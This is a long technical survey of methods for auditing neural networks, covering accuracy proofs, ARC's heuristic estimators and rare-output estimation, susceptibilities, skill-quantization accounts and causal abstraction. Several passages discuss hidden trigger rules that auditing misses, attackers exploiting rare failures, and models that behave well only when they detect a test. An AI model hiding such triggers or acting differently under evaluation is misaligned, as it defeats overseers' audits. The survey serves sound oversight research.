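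The actual error of this approximation was 3 to 5 per cent, but a proof that avoided running every input could only guarantee an error of at most 48 to 70 per cent. Any bound below 100 per cent counts as informative, although a naive calculation already gives about 85 per cent. The bound is loose because the proof must assume that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere, and it can't account for rectangles that are too tall partly cancelling neighbours that are too short. It also limits only the error of one layer's approximation, not the number of wrong answers.

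Most neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which the main formula left out. This wave strengthens the correct answer for pairs of numbers where the main formula gives only a weak signal, though it could easily have been mistaken for noise.

These results show that hundreds of neurons don't necessarily implement hundreds of independent rules. However, both studies rely on the symmetry of their tasks. Every position on a clock is equivalent to every other, which isn't true of ordinary numbers up to 1,000. Few of the tasks people give language models have comparable symmetry.

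### Attempts on larger models

No known accuracy bound of this kind covers anything larger than a one-layer network trained on a single artificial task. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers have 8,320 parameters, about a millionth as many as Llama3-8B. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says that getting informative bounds for much larger models is an open problem. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how researchers could "in principle" construct a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that covers several layers. In such a proof, the error limit would still pass from layer to layer, and a further error would arise when several features act on the same neuron.

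Researchers who work with larger models have proved narrower claims. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2. The circuit chose correctly on every prompt in a fixed set of 1,280. Somani replaced attention heads with short programs and retrained parts of the circuit, so the proof applies to the rebuilt model. In a similar task with brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale researchers must build a version of the model that they can verify.

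Other proofs cover small regions around chosen inputs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied two attention heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated names. They tried to prove that each head would still attend most to the same word under slight changes to the numbers that represent each word. They succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. They extended the method to a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, though their results for deeper layers depend on an error estimate from samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits in image-recognition networks that provably give nearly the same output as the full network throughout a region around each chosen image.

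Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar methods to the dictionaries that auditors would use to list features. They prove a bound on how far a sparse autoencoder can depart from GPT-2's activity when synonyms replace the words of a sentence. Special training reduced this bound by about 90 per cent at one layer. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features that the feature would remain among the strongest. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which often changes its prediction when a single word is replaced. Their verifiers can't yet handle a whole model, so they check each layer separately.

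### What a bound certifies

A bound on accuracy certifies how often a model is right on a stated distribution of inputs. For an auditor who needs only that, random sampling is a strong alternative to proof. An auditor who tested one of the list models on 10,000 random lists and found eight errors could be 95 per cent confident that its accuracy was above 99.8 per cent. The three-number proof establishes with certainty only that accuracy is at least 95.31 per cent, and it took far more work to devise.

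A proof could in theory rule out rare failures that a sample would miss, but only if the bound is very close to 100 per cent. A bound of 95.31 per cent allows about 787,000 wrong answers. A hidden rule that made the model fail on every list beginning with 7 and 13 would affect just 4,096 lists, so this bound can't rule out such a rule.

A performance bound also doesn't show which method a model uses. Brute force gives a bound of 100 per cent both for the adding model with 30 rules and for the one that moves round a circle. A compact proof uses an explanation of the mechanism, but that explanation can be partly false. Suppose an auditor mistook the first adding model's top range rule for the second's, which has no upper limit. The idealised model would still match the real one on every test sum, so the verifier would correctly return 100 per cent, but the auditor would be wrong about how the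 real model handles 150 + 70.

Gross and colleagues say that their approach works for other input distributions and for any formally defined measure of performance. But nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, or knows the exact distribution of what the public will ask. The choice of distribution matters even when the proof covers every input. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million lists contain only numbers below 7, where copying is least reliable. A model could get all of these lists wrong and still have an accuracy of 99.92 per cent, but it would always be wrong for someone who asked only about numbers below 7.

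## Statistical descriptions of the whole ensemble

An auditor who doesn't need a worst-case guarantee may rely on the fact that unrelated errors mostly cancel. An aggregate description summarizes the ensemble's total effect statistically, without listing the individual rules. It might give the rules' average push towards the right answer, how much that push varies across inputs, and how much the rules vary together.

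*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of fifteen perfectly elastic balls that start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. Nobody can track all the possible collisions. But if we treat the balls as independent, each has almost exactly a 50 per cent chance of being on either half after twenty seconds, so the chance that most of them are on the left is also 50 per cent. Averages over parts predict a whole well when no small group of parts dominates the total, the parts vary mostly independently, and the averages are over the right inputs.

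### Two hundred rules that vary together

Suppose a model chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer by adding up the contributions of 200 rules, and answers wrongly when the total is below zero. Across the test inputs, each rule contributes 0.1 towards the right answer on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the contributions are approximately normally distributed, a single rule favours the wrong answer on 42 per cent of inputs, which is only slightly better than chance.

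The total has a mean of 200 × 0.1 = 20. If ρ is the correlation between any two rules, its standard deviation is

0.5 × √(200 × (1 + 199ρ)).

If the rules are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 7.1. The mean is 2.8 standard deviations above zero, so the total falls below zero, and the model fails, about 0.2 per cent of the time. With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation is about 23.4 and the failure rate is about 20 per cent. That correlation makes the model fail over 80 times as often, but someone who compared two of these rules on a few hundred inputs probably wouldn't notice it.

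Adding more rules hardly helps when their pushes are correlated. With 10,000 independent rules, the model would almost never fail, but with a correlation of 0.05 it would still fail on about 19 per cent of inputs. Each rule's push can be modelled as the sum of 0.1, a part shared by all the rules on a given input, and a part of its own. Adding rules makes their own parts cancel, but the shared part remains. For a correlation of 0.05, the shared part has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so it falls below −0.1 and outweighs the average push on about 19 per cent of inputs.

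An input change that makes the rules fail together matters more than the number of rules. Llama3-8B's arithmetic neurons share an obvious weakness, since only six attention heads are needed to bring them the numbers and the operator for an addition. If an unusual wording caused those heads to copy the wrong number, thousands of neurons would respond to the wrong sum at once. An auditor who had found almost no correlation between the rules' failures on ordinary prompts could not assume the same for that wording.

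Random sampling makes this calculation unnecessary on familiar inputs. The calculation is useful for inputs that the auditor can't sample, but those are also the inputs for which the correlation is hardest to know.

### Inputs that averages miss

Safety often depends on rare inputs, or on inputs that someone has chosen because the model fails on them, and averages are least informative about these. Suppose that on one input in a million, all 200 independent rules push the wrong way by 0.5. The model always fails on that input, but the exception changes each rule's average by less than a millionth and raises the variance of the total only from 50 to about 50.01. The auditor still estimates a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, even though anyone who knows the exception can use it to make the model fail every time.

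An attacker may not need a hidden exception, because at a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, trying 1,000 random inputs gives about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure.

A statistical method might be able to estimate the probability of a dangerous behaviour even when the behaviour is far too rare to appear in a sample. Estimating such probabilities is one of the main aims of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment.

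### Presuming independence until someone finds a connection

ARC's approach grew out of work by Christiano and colleagues on heuristic arguments, which use deduction to reach a best guess without proving it. ("Heuristic" has its ordinary sense here and doesn't refer to a model's learned rules.) When nobody knows how two events are related, a person making such an argument assumes they are independent and multiplies their probabilities, then drops the assumption if someone points out a connection.

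The method is common in number theory. A number near 10,000 has about a 1 in 9 chance of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about 1 in 85 numbers, so we would expect roughly one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. Accounting for known connections between the two events raises the estimate by about 30 per cent. The only neighbouring primes, x and x + 1, are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even. If we overlooked this and assumed independence again, we would expect just as many pairs of neighbouring primes and conclude that there are infinitely many with probability 1. The probability from a heuristic argument therefore accounts for chance but not for the possibility that everyone has overlooked something.

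Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, to do this kind of reasoning systematically. It would always give a best guess and revise it as arguments come in, whereas a proof verifier gives no output until it receives a valid proof. They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have and say they know of no estimator with all of them. They also expect that a valid argument will sometimes make an estimate worse. With the 200 rules, for instance, one group of correlations might raise the failure rate and another might lower it, so an auditor who found only one group could get a less accurate estimate than one who assumed the rules were all independent.

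The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how much independence can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. A detector might class a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. An auditor could estimate this from about three million samples by measuring each condition separately, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. The shortcut depends entirely on independence. If one input in ten that met the first condition also met the other two, the true probability would be 10⁻⁷, a hundred billion times higher than the estimate.

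ARC therefore wants to give its estimators an explanation of the network's structure, including any such connections. The explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it. A heuristic ensemble therefore doesn't need a description shorter than the network's weights, which are already far shorter than a table of its outputs. In the performance proofs, a false explanation could only weaken the guarantee, but ARC doesn't require its estimator to check the explanation, so a false one could produce a wrong estimate. ARC hopes instead to have an algorithm build the explanation by observing the network's training.

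ARC judges its progress by the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that for any type of network, some "mechanistic" estimator with a suitable explanation can match the accuracy of random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main requirement is never to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, a rough argument gives an average output of 0, and 100 tested inputs all give an output of 1. Random sampling would put the average near 1, but a mechanistic estimator would raise the estimate only to about 0.0001 without a structural reason to expect the same output from the other inputs. This caution is appropriate for a model that might behave well only when it detects a test.

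### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a small transformer gives a particular token the highest logit on random inputs. The models had one, two or four layers, and there were eight kinds of input, such as strings of Python tokens or Spanish words. For each model and kind of input, they chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

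Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token and then correct for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more likely than normal, the input counts for a thousandth as much. One method adjusts each position in the text separately, while the other searches over whole inputs and can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, so they don't need to find an input that produces the token. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. The more complex one splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, assumes they are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If each part contributes about half of what the output requires,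 an event with a probability of one in 100 million should show up after about 10,000 samples.

To score an estimate q of a true probability p, Wu and Hilton used

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate that is four times too low or eleven times too high scores about 1.5. These are the averages over all eight kinds of input:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
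| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Two parts presumed independent | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search by separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Searching worked better than extrapolating, and presuming independence worked less well in deeper models. With many more samples, the method that splits the activity into two parts improved, but it levelled off at a worse score than the searches. The researchers conclude that the problem was the presumption of independence, not a shortage of samples. The two parts were uncorrelated by construction, but they must still have depended on each other in some more complicated way.

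Even the best scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in a real audit. The researchers adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, but an auditor of a large model would seldom know the true probabilities of comparable rare outputs. The tests also covered only single-token outputs, which a developer could filter out, and random inputs whose tokens were chosen independently. Real harm more often comes from long answers or a series of actions.

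The researchers remain interested in extrapolation because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that yields a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy because the codes behave as if they were random. A well-hidden trigger in a model might be just as hard to find.

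The objection about selected inputs has a partial answer. An auditor could define a distribution so broad that it gives every input the model might receive at least a tiny probability, then estimate the probability of a catastrophe over that distribution. This would work only if a catastrophe were defined so strictly that the model couldn't cause one by accident, and if the estimate were extraordinarily precise. If an attacker's prompt has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the broad distribution, an estimator that can't distinguish 10⁻³⁰ from zero provides no protection against that prompt.

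*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem, also for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It breaks a rare event into a sequence of less demanding levels and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next. An event with a probability of one in 100 million could be split into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The paper also proposes a new family of scoring rules, because an underestimate may lead auditors to miss a real failure and an overestimate may lead them to investigate a false alarm.

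### From random weights to trained ones

After the work on rare outputs, ARC turned to simpler networks with random weights, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of a multi-layer perceptron from its weights, without running it on any input. The method starts with a bell-curve distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer transforms it.

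Each distribution is described by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, so the calculation for the 200 rules used only these two orders. Higher-order cumulants capture dependence that doesn't show up in pairs. Suppose three rules each push by +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third pushes by −1 when the first two agree and by +1 when they differ. Any two of these rules are independent. But if −1 is the wrong direction, the third rule is wrong whenever the first two both are, so all three fail together a quarter of the time, instead of an eighth as they would if all three were independent.

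The researchers tested networks with 4 to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. They obtained the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. For networks 256 neurons wide, their best methods had about a thousandth of the squared error of random sampling for the same amount of computation with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. More evenly spread sampling improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of ten. With eight hidden layers, the best methods began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants, although the theory predicts that they would outperform sampling again in wider networks.

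The cumulant method also did well on rare events. The researchers changed the network so that it output 1 if a certain quantity exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, then compared the method with sampling that used a similar amount of computation (5,695 runs). Sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,695. The cumulant method's typical error was still less than 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and the method beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

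These results are impressive for a method that uses none of the network's outputs, but random networks have learned nothing and so contain no heuristics. Training selects weights that work together, and a presumption of independence misses such connections. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only for random networks. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC also reports substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second is trained. It doesn't expect cumulants to be enough for these networks, because in the worst case the largest cumulants may be among the high orders that the method leaves out.

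This work is still at an early stage, even for tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* describes a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, some of which learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers used the ten parameters of one network, which handles lists of two numbers, to calculate that it should make about one error in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less fully understand a 32-parameter network that handles lists of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy.

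The next network the researchers studied closely has 432 parameters and is right 95.3 per cent of the time on lists of ten numbers. They found that several of its 16 neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out. But most of the other neurons are too densely connected for this kind of analysis, and the researchers couldn't use what they had learned to estimate the network's accuracy. They would consider matching random sampling on this network a major breakthrough, and Llama3-8B has almost 20 million times as many parameters.

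*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of the organisation's researchers, acknowledges this gap. It says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The researcher wants an analysis to divide the network into simple pieces that are independent of one another and therefore "can't conspire", because deception would come from how the parts interact.

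### Measuring how a network responds to small changes

Another group of researchers describes a trained network by how it responds to small disturbances. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Their central measure of this response is the susceptibility, which *Structural Inference* (2025) used to study small language models.

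To calculate susceptibilities, researchers generate many slightly altered versions of the network's weights, favouring versions that still predict text well. For each version, they record a quantity φ that depends on one component, such as an attention head. They also record ℓ, the version's error in predicting a particular token, and L, its average error over all text. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) defines the component's susceptibility for that token as

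χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L],

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose four altered versions have φ values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and their values of ℓ − L are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The covariance is −0.0125, so the susceptibility is 0.0125. A value near zero would mean that changes in φ have no consistent relationship with how well the model predicts this token.

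Repeating this for many tokens and components produces a large table. Researchers then look for the main patterns in the table, each of which links certain kinds of text to certain parts of the network. The result is an aggregate description because it can show that a group of heads matters for a kind of text without stating any rule the heads follow.

The best evidence that these patterns reflect something real comes from changing a model's training. *Patterning* (2026) used one of the main patterns in a small language model's susceptibilities to decide which training texts should count more or less. This sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit, a mechanism that continues repeated sequences. For example, if a text has already mentioned "Ms Okafor", the circuit helps to predict "Okafor" after the next "Ms". In an artificial bracket-matching task, *Patterning* also used a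 related measure from the same theory, the local learning coefficient, to select which of two algorithms a network would learn. For method certification, influencing which algorithm a network learns might be more useful than identifying it afterwards.

Their reasoning assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions the theory favours, which isn't guaranteed. Researchers may also be able to measure a change without understanding it. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes five stages that earlier researchers had found in the development of a small model. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, and then develops the heads that form the induction circuit. Nobody had determined what mainly changed in the fifth stage. According to *Towards Spectroscopy*, the earlier studies had established the usefulness of susceptibilities only for very small language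 models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies the theory to much larger ones.

Susceptibilities also can't reveal a rule, such as the one about 777, that none of the chosen texts activate.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Michaud and colleagues, gives a statistical account of how a model acquires its abilities. A language model's average error falls smoothly as developers increase its size or its training data, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. The paper suggests that the smooth curve is an average over many small jumps.

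*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises the account in three hypotheses: networks learn discrete units of computation, called quanta; they learn the most useful quanta first; and the frequency with which quanta are useful follows a power law, with a few common quanta and a very long tail of rare ones.

Suppose the k-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and that lacking a skill always costs the same when it is needed. After a model has learned the first n skills, the error that remains is proportional to

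1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + 1/(n + 3)² + …,

which is close to 1/n. A model with 1,000 skills would therefore have about a tenth of the remaining error of a model with 100. We can predict this smooth improvement without knowing what any of the skills are.

The account could help an auditor forecast abilities. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if researchers could estimate how often a skill would help with the training text, they might predict when a model will acquire it. But they also say that if their hypothesis is right, understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta", so anyone who needs to know what a particular model can do would still have to list them. A quantum may also be much larger than a heuristic, since a single skill such as adding two numbers could involve thousands of neurons.

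Later researchers have kept the idea of discrete skills but questioned whether they are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the account usually treats skills as separate contributions that add up, which leaves largely unexplained how some skills build on others. It also notes that the units researchers discover often don't correspond to interpretable skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If several skills depend on one earlier skill, a fault in that skill would make them all fail together, as happened with the 200 rules that shared a part.

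*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the account can accurately predict how error falls as models get larger, but usually underestimates how fast error falls during training. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which AI models tend to learn skills one after another, and finds that its predictions seem closer to published results in some cases. It doesn't claim that the domino model fully describes how AI models improve either.

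Forecasts may also miss skills that are still forming. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learned useful internal features while performing poorly, then suddenly mastered the task. An auditor who tested such a model just before the jump would have found no sign of the skill in its answers.

The long tail of rare skills is the most troublesome part for safety. A skill that helps with one token in a billion barely changes average error, so the smooth curve looks the same whether or not the model has it.

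## Treating many rules as one approximate procedure

A statistical description may predict how often a model fails, but it doesn't describe a method that anyone could certify. An auditor might instead treat the ensemble of heuristics as a single procedure and accept an imperfect match. The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise. Researchers propose a small causal diagram of variables and steps as a high-level model of the network, then check whether changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the diagram.

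### Swapping the carry

A diagram of column addition for two-digit numbers has variables for the sum of the units digits, the sum of the tens digits, and the carry, which is 1 if the units digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. If we run the diagram on 27 + 64 but set the carry to 0, its value for 18 + 11, the answer becomes 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Parasite Features* to ask whether Llama 3.1 8B has a carry.

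To make the same change in a network, researchers have to find where it represents the carry, but a variable in the diagram rarely corresponds to one neuron. A layer's activity can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A common method, distributed alignment search, rotates these axes so that each new coordinate is a mixture of many neurons. Training adjusts the rotation until swapping a few of the new coordinates between inputs changes the output as the diagram predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious procedure checks each pair and compares the results. Researchers couldn't find this procedure's variables in any groups of neurons, but they did find them after rotating the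 axes.

Let r₁ be the layer's activity on 27 + 64 and r₂ its activity on 18 + 11, and let P be the operation that keeps only the chosen coordinates. The researchers replace r₁ with

r₁ + P(r₂ − r₁)

and let the rest of the network run as usual. This is called an interchange intervention, and it is a form of activation patching. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the diagram predicts.

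An IIA of 1 is a perfect match, but the baseline is about 0.5 rather than 0, because a swap that did nothing would score that much. The carry is 1 for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, so two random sums have the same carry about half the time. When they do, the diagram predicts that the swap won't change the output.

A heuristic ensemble can pass this test, because a variable may be spread over any number of rules. If we run the 30-rule adding model on 36 + 57 but substitute the last-digit points from 12 + 15, it answers 97, because the range rule still favours the nineties and the last-digit points now favour 7. All swaps of this kind on the test sums give the answers predicted by "find the last digit, find the range and combine them", so that procedure is an exact high-level model of the 30 rules. Column addition is not an exact model, because replacing the units sum of 36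 + 57 with that of 12 + 15 also removes the carry and gives 87. A single swap can therefore distinguish the two procedures, even though they agree on all 10,000 test sums.

### What an approximate match leaves open

Language models seldom match a diagram this well. For example, when Baeumel and colleagues swapped groups of digit neurons in Llama 3 8B, the model often did not give the answer a column procedure predicts.

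Saying that a network approximately implements a procedure means that a certain share of swaps between certain inputs produce the predicted answer. The average doesn't show where the failures are. An IIA of 0.9 on sums up to 99 could mean that one swap in ten fails at random, or that every swap fails when the first number ends in 8. It is also no evidence about sums outside that range, such as 150 + 70. The range where a result holds can be narrow. Lee and colleagues give the example of a feature for refusing requests, which researchers found in a model's activity on text formatted as a chat but which didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

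Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the procedure for comparing pairs except in one case, where it treats two different objects as the same. We could say that it follows the simple procedure but misrepresents those objects, or we could add the exception to the diagram, which would then fit perfectly. By their definition, the network strictly implements only the diagram with the exception. They suggest that the simple diagram might still explain more, because simpler procedures may predict better in general, or because a larger system may tend to correct the deviation as an error.

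Once developers stop training a model, nothing corrects it, so for an auditor the case for the simple diagram depends on how well it predicts the model's behavior. The diagram is poor evidence that the model lacks a particular rule, because even an excellent approximation could leave out the rule about 777.

### Five tasks and ten changes

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high-level model helps predict a language model's errors on unfamiliar inputs. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took diagrams for five tasks from earlier research. They located the variables using prompts that the language model had answered correctly, then changed the prompts in two ways per task, choosing changes that made it less accurate.

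| Task | Variable | Changes, with the model's accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IOI: give the name that appears only once in a story about two people | Whether that name came first or second | Chinese names (98% to 83%); reworded prompt (98% to 71%) |
| PriceTag: say whether a price lies between two bounds | Whether the price passes each bound | Another currency sign (96% to 91%); typing errors (96% to 80%) |
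| RAVEL: name the country a city is in | The country | Prompt in another language (90% to 86%); different worked examples (90% to 78%) |
| MMLU: answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the chosen option | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on (65% to 60%); a distracting extra option (65% to 55%) |
| UnlearnHP: pretend to know nothing about the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages (97% to 96%); reworded prompt (97% to 92%) |

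The researchers' main method is counterfactual simulation. Suppose the test prompt is "Ana and Tom were working at the library. Tom decided to give a book to", and the model answers "Ana", the first name. The researchers copy the activity that encodes the name's position from this run into runs on other prompts that the model has answered correctly. If the position determined the answer, the model should now give the first name in each of those prompts too. The more consistently it does so, the more confidently the method predicts that "Ana" was right. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it requires many model runs for each test prompt.

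Value probing takes less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier to distinguish the variable's possible values, here "first" and "second", using prompts that the model answers correctly. They predict a mistake on a test prompt if the classifier's highest probability for any value is low, perhaps because the model's activity lies between the two groups or outside both.

Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The researchers scored the methods by AUC-ROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

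Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings. On average, it scored 13.84 per cent better than earlier baselines, which used either the model's confidence in its answer or internal activity chosen without regard to what it causes. With Chinese names, it scored 0.997, while the best confidence measure scored 0.767. Value probing was less dependable, with scores from 0.61 to 0.87.

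The clearest result comes from another RAVEL experiment, in which all the worked examples in the prompt came from one country. With examples from Vietnam, the model got 89 per cent of answers right, and the best confidence measure and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the best confidence measure became less informative, scoring 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

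### Where the advantage disappears

On familiar MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues think counterfactual simulation did worse because their diagram for MMLU is very incomplete. The questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share only the multiple-choice format, so the diagram covers how the model turns a chosen option into a letter but not how it chooses the option. Most tasks people give language models are more like MMLU than like picking one of two names. Counterfactual simulation beat confidence by 0.810 to 0.770 on MMLU with the distracting option, so even an incomplete diagram can be useful.

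Prediction also depends on whether the auditor can recognise the model's answer. PriceTag answers are free text. With a new currency sign, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 when the researchers extracted the "yes" or "no", but only 0.624, no better than confidence, when they compared the opening words of the output.

A closer match between diagram and network doesn't always make errors easier to predict. Variables with a higher IIA were generally better predictors of errors, but this relationship broke down as IIA approached 1. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model computing these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. An auditor who chose the account with the highest IIA could therefore choose a poor predictor of the model's mistakes. The researchers propose using the prediction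 score as a second criterion when two candidates have a similar IIA.

The experiment also covers only one kind of unfamiliar input. All ten changes keep the task the same and alter its presentation or the examples it uses. The researchers also discarded answers they couldn't classify as right or wrong. The results are good evidence about reworded prompts but much weaker evidence about requests unlike any of the five tasks.

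### Success without a systematic solution

The assumption behind counterfactual simulation, that a consistently right model "must implement a systematic solution", is too strong as a general claim. A memorised table of 10,000 sums is consistently right on those sums, but it has no intermediate variables to swap. One of the five tasks, finding a city's country, is close to this case because it is a lookup. Huang and colleagues also noticed that the model might take a shortcut in PriceTag. When the price fails the check against the lower bound, the model seems to answer "no" without using the check against the upper bound. This doesn't change the answer, but the diagram with two checks doesn't quite describe what the model does.

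The method can still work without the assumption if the rules all act through a shared variable. For example, hundreds of heuristics might each contribute to the model's representation of the country, and a later step might use the result. When an odd prompt disrupts the heuristics, the representation becomes unclear and copying it into other prompts no longer gives consistent answers, so the method correctly predicts an error even if nobody has identified the individual heuristics.

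If some rules bypass the shared variable, the method raises false alarms. Suppose the model names most countries through that variable but has separate rules that promote the answer directly for a few famous capitals. Copying the variable from a prompt about Paris into another prompt would then fail to produce "France", and the method would wrongly predict a mistake.

The opposite failure is more serious. For example, the second adding model, whose top range rule has no upper limit, answers 190 to 150 + 70. An auditor who reads the variables off that answer concludes that the range is the 190s and the last digit is 0. Copying the range points into 36 + 57 gives 193, and copying the last-digit points gives 90, as the diagram predicts. The wrong answer passes every check because the variables determine it in the usual way, and only the range has the wrong value. The auditor could catch the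 error by working out the correct range from the numbers being added, but could then just as easily check the sum. The method should therefore work well when an unfamiliar input breaks the mechanism, but badly when the mechanism runs normally and its rules are wrong for that input.

### Predicting mistakes and predicting answers

Even a perfect score in these experiments would mean only that the method can tell right answers from wrong ones. Counterfactual simulation starts from the model's answer to the test prompt, so it can flag a suspicious answer but can't predict what the model will do on a prompt nobody has run.

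The diagram itself does make such forecasts as long as the model follows it, because the model will then give the diagram's answer, which in these tasks is the correct one. Once the model departs from the diagram, the auditor knows only that the answer is probably wrong. That is enough to predict the answer in PriceTag, where the only alternative to "yes" is "no", but not in RAVEL, which covers 158 countries. An auditor who knew only that the second adding model approximates addition could at best predict that it would get 150 + 70 wrong, not that it would answer 190. Knowing which wrong answer to expect matters for safety, because a refusal, a harmless mistake and a dangerous instruction can all be wrong answers to the same request.

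The balanced test sets also make flagging look easier than it would be in use. Suppose a model is right 96 per cent of the time, and a method flags 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 20 per cent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 32 of the 40 wrong ones and 192 of the 960 right ones, so only one flagged answer in seven is wrong. Flagging could still save a human checker a lot of time, but it wouldn't justify rejecting every flagged answer.

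### When any algorithm fits any network

Everything so far depends on how researchers translate between network and diagram. A rotation is a simple translation. Some evidence suggests that networks also represent information in ways a rotation can't pick out, which is a reason to allow more flexible translations. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without any restriction on the translation, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, which makes causal abstraction uninformative.

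The proof makes some further assumptions, which the researchers consider reasonable in practice. The most important are that a layer's activity uniquely identifies the input, and that for every possible output there is some activity that produces it. A sufficiently complex translation can then, in effect, identify both inputs from their activity, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supply whatever activity makes the network give that answer. The swap therefore succeeds even if the network has nothing like the algorithm's variables.

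Their experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. For the task of picking the right name, they used a flexible enough translation to match the procedure to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, with an IIA of 1. They also matched the procedure to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that had failed to learn the task.

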